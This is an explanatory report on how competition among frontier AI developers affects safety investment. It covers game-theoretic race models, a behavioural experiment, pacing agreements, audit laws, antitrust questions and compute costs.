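Efficiency gains spread partly because rivals can buy the same chips and learn from published methods. Open-weight models speed this up because many companies compete to serve them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models through OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 a year later. The 14 most widely available open models were each offered by at least ten of those companies.

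Technical progress alone cuts the cost of a given result about threefold a year, and prices have fallen by as much as tenfold a year. A rival improving at those rates would match the doubled throughput in the example in roughly four to eight months. The lead would last longer if the developer kept improving too, or if its advantage came from chips that others couldn't buy.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers whose models offer the best available combination of quality and price, up from two developers three years earlier. It finds that they typically hold that position for only a few months. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard measure of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized competitors to about five.

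A developer that finds a cheaper way to serve its models has a few months to use the savings to win customers or improve its models. After that, competition forces it to pass most of the savings on to buyers, except where demand still exceeds the supply of chips.

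## The case that competition erodes investment in safety

A developer whose lead lasts only a few months has little time to test a model before a rival catches up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of this concern, in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

### How a narrow lead limits safety

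In the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if a rival builds a safe AI first has an enmity close to 1, even if it feels no hostility towards the rival.

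Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Since a safe win is worth 1, its expected payoff from overtaking is then just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

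The leader would suffer from a disaster too, so it wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. Its best choice is therefore s = Δ/e, or complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the risk to 40%. The follower then expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it accepts defeat and slightly less than 0.3 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to try.

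This is also the safest outcome that can last. If the follower dropped all its precautions anyway, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, even at an enmity of 0.5.

The model measures a team's lead as a fraction of the time that complete precautions would take. If they would take ten months, a three-month lead counts as 0.3. If they would take three months, the same lead allows complete safety. Short leads at the frontier are therefore dangerous in this model only if making a system safe takes much longer than the lead. Making today's models safe may take a few weeks of testing, but nobody knows how long it would take for the transformative AI that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

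### What more information and more teams do

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. They compared cases in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's. They considered the last case realistic for research in which nobody knows how hard the problem is.

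If a team that knows nothing cuts safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

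| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, a close follower knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, and the leader has to respond. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks.

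More teams usually mean more danger, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink and each team has a smaller chance of winning safely. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ (the importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

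### Why more firms spend more on speed

In this model, teams give up only speed when they choose more safety. Companies also have to decide where to put their researchers and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, spreading the same resources over more firms increases both the total amount devoted to speed and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe.

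A simpler example with invented numbers behaves in the same way. An industry has a fixed budget, which its firms share equally. A firm's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of all spending on speed. The chance of disaster is the share of the whole budget that goes on speed, so if firms spend 40% on speed and 60% on safety, the risk is 40%. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 20. If each firm does the best it can given what the others spend, the results are:

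| Firms | Budget spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected value for each firm | Expected value for a firm that spends nothing on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | +20.8 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 56% | +3.7 | −7.4 |
| 4 | 63% | −3.1 | −9.4 |
| 5 | 67% | −6.7 | −10.7 |

When a firm speeds up, it makes the prize less likely to be safe, whichever firm wins. If two equal firms compete, each expects to win half the time and so bears half of the expected loss from speeding up, but if five compete, each bears only a fifth and its rivals bear the rest. A small firm also gains more by speeding up, because its rivals hold most of the chance of winning and it can take more from them.

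With four firms, each would be better off if AGI never arrived, but none would gain by leaving the race. A firm that stopped spending on speed would lower the risk of disaster from 63% to 47%, but it would give up any chance of the prize and still suffer if a rival caused a disaster. If all four halved their spending on speed, the risk would fall to 31% and each could expect to gain about 11. But each would then be tempted to speed up again.

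Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the number of firms at which the expected value turns negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms beyond this point "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical size in the example, between three and four firms, depends on the numbers chosen. If each firm lost 1 instead of 20 in a disaster, the expected value would stay positive until there were 12 firms. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the prize or the loss, so we can't use the model to determine whether today's industry is above the critical size.

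Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the same threshold and raises it when the number is above. The reason is probably timing. Below the threshold, firms look forward to AGI and spend on speed partly to have it sooner. Extra resources already bring it closer, so firms gain less by hurrying and can put more into safety. Above the threshold, firms expect to lose from AGI and hold back partly to delay it. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so holding back achieves less and competing to be first dominates their decisions. Adding impatience to the example produces this pattern.

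Cheaper chips or better access to capital could therefore make a race between two firms safer but a race between ten more dangerous. A policy that limits computing power could make a race more dangerous if only a few firms are competing.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the model helps explain why company leaders warn about AI while building it, and why some ask for regulation. A rule that slows everyone could benefit a firm that would lose by slowing down alone. Companies might also ask for rules because compliance is harder for smaller competitors, so public statements aren't enough to show which motive a company has. The model gives only the direction of the effect. Gan (2026) tries to estimate its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

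### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible risk may not make companies stop, because a firm that waits suffers from a rival's catastrophe as much as from its own. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the firm that deploys it first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 10, the chance that it is safe is 60%, and each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 − 10 = −20, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −0.4 × 100 = −40. If each firm lost 200 in a catastrophe, the figures would be −60 and −80, and going first would still be better by 20, because the larger loss lowers both values equally.

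Tan calls the range of prizes for which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, a firm prefers going first to coming second whenever the prize exceeds about 17, but it breaks even only above about 83. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the upper limit to 150 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival is certain to deploy. If both firms waited, neither would lose anything. A larger catastrophe therefore favours restraint if the rival might also wait. With a catastrophe loss of 100, waiting is better than deploying if the firm thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait too. With a loss of 200, that threshold falls to 25%. Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from the period before one starts, when cooperation may be possible.

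Tan also argues that restraint is harder when a firm believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, because going first then reduces the expected harm as well as winning the prize. In the example, a firm that puts the rival's chance of safe deployment at 50% and its own at 60% raises its expected payoff by another 10 by going first, and this gain grows with the harm a catastrophe would cause. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest, so at least some of them would be racing on a mistaken belief.

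### Whether rivals can stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, and in Tan's model the race ends with a single deployment. Real companies can watch each other and change their minds.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continue development for as long as they like, where each immediately sees if the other stops for good. A firm that expects its rival to follow will stop once the risk from further progress exceeds the proportional gain in profit. For example, a month of development that would raise all future profits by 2% is not worth a 3% chance of ending the industry. Because each firm can see the other stop, both stop by the time the risk exceeds the gain.

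This result does not hold if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if they strongly suspect that the rival will never stop. Both may then race until a disaster occurs. Faster detection can also make matters worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead made races more dangerous, whereas *Racing to Ruin* found that information about who has stopped helps. An arrangement that lets companies verify a pause without revealing how capable their models are would fit both findings.

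In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also resume after a pause. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI system is ahead of it. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 10%. Both firms then do better at the slower pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

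Each firm would still be tempted to pull ahead alone. When risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high risk only pacing can. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, because the firms here can respond to each other's restraint.

The result is less reassuring than it may seem, because firms act on the harm to themselves and may keep racing when the risk is low for them but unacceptable to everyone else. Pacing also becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

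Company leaders have described their situation in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but he said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Whether there is one winner, and who pays for mistakes

The market for today's models has more than one winner. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions, their models overtake each other every few months, and customers often use several at once. In Tan's formula, letting the second firm keep a quarter of the prize raises the value at which firms rush to deploy from about 17 to 33. If the two firms shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to go first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a valuable second place means low enmity, and a firm with an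 enmity of 0.3 and a lead of 0.3 can choose complete safety.

Companies may still expect a single winner eventually, especially if AI becomes able to build better AI and the leader's advantage compounds. If so, the race models are a better description of the future developers fear than of their current situation, but that fear could influence what they spend today.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, drop several of the starker assumptions. They consider two firms that sell to customers, pay for part of the harm they cause and can withdraw an AI model that turns out to be unsafe. Each firm can release its model immediately or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but not all of it.

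A race to the bottom can still occur under these conditions. Even when both firms would do best by testing first, each may release early because it expects the other to. The danger is greater when the two models rely on similar technology. A head start brings extra market share only if the rival's model is also safe enough to sell, which is more likely when the models are alike. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so this result probably applies to them.

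But competition can also make firms too cautious. A release shows whether a model is safe, and when the technologies are similar, a rival can learn from it without releasing its own model. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even when both would earn more by releasing. As the probability that a model is unsafe rises, firms go from racing to waiting too long, and finally to a point where neither would release early even if they decided together.

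Withdrawing a model limits the damage only if someone notices the problem in time. A developer can take down a chatbot that gives bad advice, but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or undo an attack that a model helped carry out.

The incentive to rush also depends on who is harmed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every firm equally. Many accidents, however, hurt the company responsible much more than its rivals. If the firm that deployed bore the whole catastrophe in Tan's example, the prize would have to exceed 83 instead of 17 before any firm rushed, and a larger catastrophe would deter firms after all.

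### Whether speed and safety compete for the same money

In most of these models, developers can gain speed only by giving up safety, but in practice some spending serves both safety and commercial goals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that because of this overlap, strong competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It finds that firms neglect catastrophic risks more, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous abilities.

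The argument about competition therefore applies poorly to everyday reliability and best to safety work that customers don't notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Adding customers to the model can also favour speed over caution. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which teams sell intermediate products and share the revenue in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster, so it earns more in every round before anyone wins. The models also leave out the long-term contracts that real developers have to pay for, which may add to the pressure to move quickly.

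### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their best response to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

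Pairs of participants played companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A setback did not affect the other player.

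| Maximum risk of setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected units each, if both always choose Safe | Expected units each, if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

The expected earnings are calculated from the rules, assuming a race of nine rounds, the average length. At 10%, a pair does slightly better by always choosing Unsafe, so there is little conflict between speed and safety. At 90%, a pair that always chooses Unsafe loses most of its money, yet participants in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

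Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the two groups was almost zero, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But they ran the groups one after another and recruited different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

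The main findings came from a search for patterns after the predictions had failed. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. An opponent's Unsafe choice raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70% in a simple analysis and to 65% in the most detailed one, if the player had just chosen Safe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the chance rose to only about 57%, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

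The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices, because being behind had no consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%, but this was significant in only one of the two detailed analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

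Online participants are a poor substitute for companies. They spent around 20 minutes on the study and played for about £2 against a stranger they would never meet again. Companies have lawyers, investors, reputations and staff who calculate risks, so a company would probably have noticed that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut the expected earnings of two reckless players by about three quarters. But companies also have far more to gain from winning and can hide what they are doing, which might make them more reckless than the participants.

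The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the race models are mainly about disasters that hurt everyone. People might take more risks when others share the harm, or fewer if they care about harming others. Every participant also had one rival, so the experiment did not test whether people would choose Safe more often with no rival, or less often with five.

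## How much of the haste competition explains, and which rules would change it

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three competing companies with the same three under a common rule to estimate how much competition speeds up development.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making AI models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Research speeds up as AI models improve and as the stock of chips doubles every six months.

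Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a company that develops more slowly knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. But it also spends longer exposed to risk from the models it already has. In Gan's main scenario, the added knowledge has the larger effect, so delay lowers the risk.

A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps its ordinary value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times that value. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals, who finish at the same time, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

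### When a company accepts a month's delay

Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which the total risk falls if all three companies slow down enough to finish a month later. If only one company slows down, only its own research becomes safer, and the risk falls by a third as much.

The delay also costs that company money in two ways. It receives its money a month later, which costs 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning the prize drops by about 1.7 percentage points. If an ordinary company is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, each company can expect 2 in total (its own value plus a third of the prize). The lower chance of winning then costs 0.05 (1.7% of 3), or 2.5% of that total.

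The delay therefore costs the company 2.75%, and it accepts only if a third of the value of a month is at least that much. The whole value must then be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, a company accepts the delay if

value of a month ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5. The threshold has three parts:

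0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% = about 8.3% a month

The 0.25% is the loss from waiting itself. The 0.50% arises because each company ignores how its caution benefits the other two, and the 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, all three wait together, so no company's odds of winning change, the decision takes the whole reduction in risk into account, and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

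These percentages measure hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time. When the hazard is small, lowering it by one percentage point lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about the same amount.

### What the model finds

When three companies race, each puts half its compute into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The shared rule that is best for the companies lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the risk is 47%.

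| Companies | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table assumes that extra companies add no danger at a given speed. If each one does add danger, companies may slow down when a new rival enters, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

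The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first, so that arriving early no longer improves a company's odds, lowers the risk to 12% and closes 91% of the gap. If each company must first count all the risk its research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the risk treats every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, as if it were three times as large.

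Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, it explains 44% on average. But both causes exist only because the companies are separate. A single company would not hurt its chances by waiting and would bear all the risk it created, so Gan's formula would give it the same 0.25% threshold as the common rule.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

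The risk figures are inputs to a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based them on judgement.

The model doesn't predict the racing speed either. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of k that made this their best choice. The 7.5% is therefore the amount the contest must contribute to produce the assumed speed. If companies hurry for another reason, such as a belief that their own AI will be the safest, this method still attributes that haste to the contest. No value of k gives the assumed speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%.

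The model also leaves out customer revenue, so a company gives up no sales when it moves chips from serving customers to research. For a company with more demand than it can serve, such as Anthropic, lost sales would be a reason to do less research, but a better AI model also brings in customers straight away, which is a reason to do more. Leaving out revenue also produces some implausible results. Four racing companies leave no compute for customers, and under the common rule companies keep doubling their chips while barely improving the products that would pay for them.

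The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for forecasting, because it shows which part of the threshold each remedy changes.

### What each remedy changes

| Change | What it alters | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 75% |
| One company almost stops capability research | That company's speed, and its rivals' odds | 35% at the rivals | 57% |
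| Every company spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | Safety effort, but not the reward for speed | 75% | 54% |
| Each company counts all the risk its research adds | The 0.50%, and how heavily the contest weighs | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common limit on speed, or full and immediate publication | Everything but the cost of waiting | 0.06% | 6% |

Restraint by one company alone achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company. The company's rivals slow down a little because they face less competition for the prize. If the prize were much smaller, a modest slowdown by one company would make its rivals speed up instead.

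A required safety share lowers the risk, but companies respond by racing faster. Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed, but they speed up and it ends at 66%. The response to a required share is probably too strong in the model. With 25% going to safety and 75% to capability research, there is again nothing left for customers.

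Under full publication, every company immediately shares what it learns about making models more capable. Nobody can get ahead, because a company that speeds up its own research speeds up everyone's. Each company then has the same reasons to wait as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so a company that makes a discovery keeps part of its head start. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan does not consider. In the model, research costs nothing beyond its effect on speed and risk, but a real developer that gave away its findings might never earn back the billions it spent on them.

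Liability would have to make a company pay for the danger it creates for others. Gan doesn't model liability, but does model a case in which each company counts all the risk its research adds, which is close to what perfect liability would do. In that case, the threshold falls to 2.75% and the risk to 33%. Actual liability would achieve less, because no court could collect full damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the industry. It suits accidents that the company survives.

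Consolidation reduces both competition and the risk that companies ignore. In the model, going from three companies to two cuts the risk from 75% to 53%, which is consistent with the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more firms mean more spending on speed. Consolidation might also raise prices for customers, which the model doesn't include.

### Secret progress

A common limit removes the reward for speed only if everyone keeps to it. A company that secretly speeds up while its rivals wait still improves its odds. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would collapse for this reason, but in Gan's model companies choose their speed once and can't punish a rival who breaks a promise.

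In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can respond to each other, restraint depends on how long progress stays hidden. One version assumes that a company releases an AI model a fixed time after developing it, and that rivals can't see the work until then. A company that breaks its restraint keeps the lead it builds during that delay, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

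Whether pacing lasts can depend on how long models stay hidden. In the earlier example, profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 30%, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If racing carries an 11% annual risk of disaster, pacing can last only if models stay hidden for no more than about four months. The limit rises to about eight months at 12% and about 22 months at 15%. At 25% or more, pacing can last however long models stay hidden, and below 10% it can't last at all.

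Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their unreleased models. Amodei proposed something similar in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his plan would first place independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would have to tell rivals when a company speeds up to shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

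### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments and cloud companies can also change what developers pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning but can make a system harder to keep safe.

When compute gets more expensive, companies buy less of it for both performance and safety. This lowers the risk only if doubling both budgets would make the system less safe. Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If each 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 1.5%, doubling both budgets reduces those odds by 16%, so higher prices reduce the risk. If each 1% gain lowers the odds by only 0.5%, doubling both budgets improves them by 19%, so higher prices increase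 the risk. It is not clear which case describes frontier models.

Making compute modestly cheaper for only one company can increase the risk, because rivals skimp on safety to keep up. A very large discount brings the risk close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can be careful without falling behind. That result assumes the prize for winning is fixed, however capable the AI is. If a more capable AI also earned the company more, it would still have a reason to hurry.

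Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most cautious company is reliably safer only if its rivals think safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When attitudes differ less, the subsidy can backfire by pushing a reckless rival to take more risks. The researchers checked these claims by solving many numerical cases, but they have no general proof.

The discounts in their model apply to all of a company's compute. Public money reserved for safety research would act more directly, but the models differ on how companies would react. In Gan's model, better safety research leads companies to race faster, which in most cases cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster progress on safety makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because companies that keep to it give up less growth. In both models, the risk from racing itself still falls.

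### The White House Accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

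The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

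Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed and doesn't change the reward for arriving first. Audits may still lead companies to take more care, but if the model is right, they would offset part of the gain in safety by going faster.

The outside auditors could matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where seeing a rival's internal progress helps companies keep holding back. But under the Accord the auditors report to the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings, so rivals would not find out any sooner that it had sped up.

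A binding audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, makes voluntary audit commitments mandatory, so a company that values its audit no longer has to worry that a rival will save money by skipping one. But such a law doesn't limit speed unless it also makes companies wait for the result. If all of them had to wait equally long before training or release, the law would work partly as a common limit on speed, since no company would lose its place by waiting.

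The legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI safety don't think such laws are enough. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged developers to coordinate their pace and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A state law also can't bind a developer in another country, and a limit that doesn't apply to foreign rivals may achieve little more than one company slowing down alone.

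### Whether competition law lets companies agree on pace

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pacing agreement could fall into either category. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections cover it only in part.

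Lawyers disagree about how a court would decide. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down. He says they should have presented shared safety procedures as the aim and any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law already protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body could instead forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It says there is a respectable argument for judging such a ban under the rule of reason, but doesn't predict that the ban would survive.

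Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the US authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the authorities withdrew them in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a public consultation on replacing them closed in May 2026 without producing new guidelines.

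Uncertainty about competition law may already discourage cooperation. Just Security reports that US companies have not worked together to stop rivals from copying their models, partly for fear of breaking that law. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

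Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep out newcomers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, raised a similar objection. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a plan in advance.

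Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI developers who agreed on a common safety standard could also break competition law if they promised each other not to exceed it. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that bring technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. An agreement to pace AI development would have to meet all of these conditions.

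Companies could avoid much of the legal risk if each slowed down on its own and watched whether the others followed. Restraint works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, without a contract, and US law generally allows rivals to act alike if they haven't agreed to. But public calls for everyone to slow down could later serve as evidence of an agreement. A law that set the pace would be legally safer for companies, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

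## The case that the cost structure adds to the pressure

In most models of an AI race, a company that slows down gives up only its chance of finishing first. A real developer also has to pay suppliers and satisfy investors. Its costs could add to the pressure from rivals in four ways. Payments for computing capacity are due regardless of when a model launches. A model earns the most while it is ahead of its competitors, which is rarely for long. Research, serving users and safety work all need the same chips. Investors decide whether to finance the next models largely by how fast the company is growing.

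### Payments that fall due regardless

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than the $69.8 billion it owes in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for computing.

Postponing a launch does not reduce that bill, which is rising. Microsoft's minimum payments started in November, SpaceXAI is due to reach full delivery in December, and more capacity from Broadcom and AMD follows in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink as hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. If a company with little money in reserve is relying on a new model to bring in that revenue, the launch date matters a great deal.

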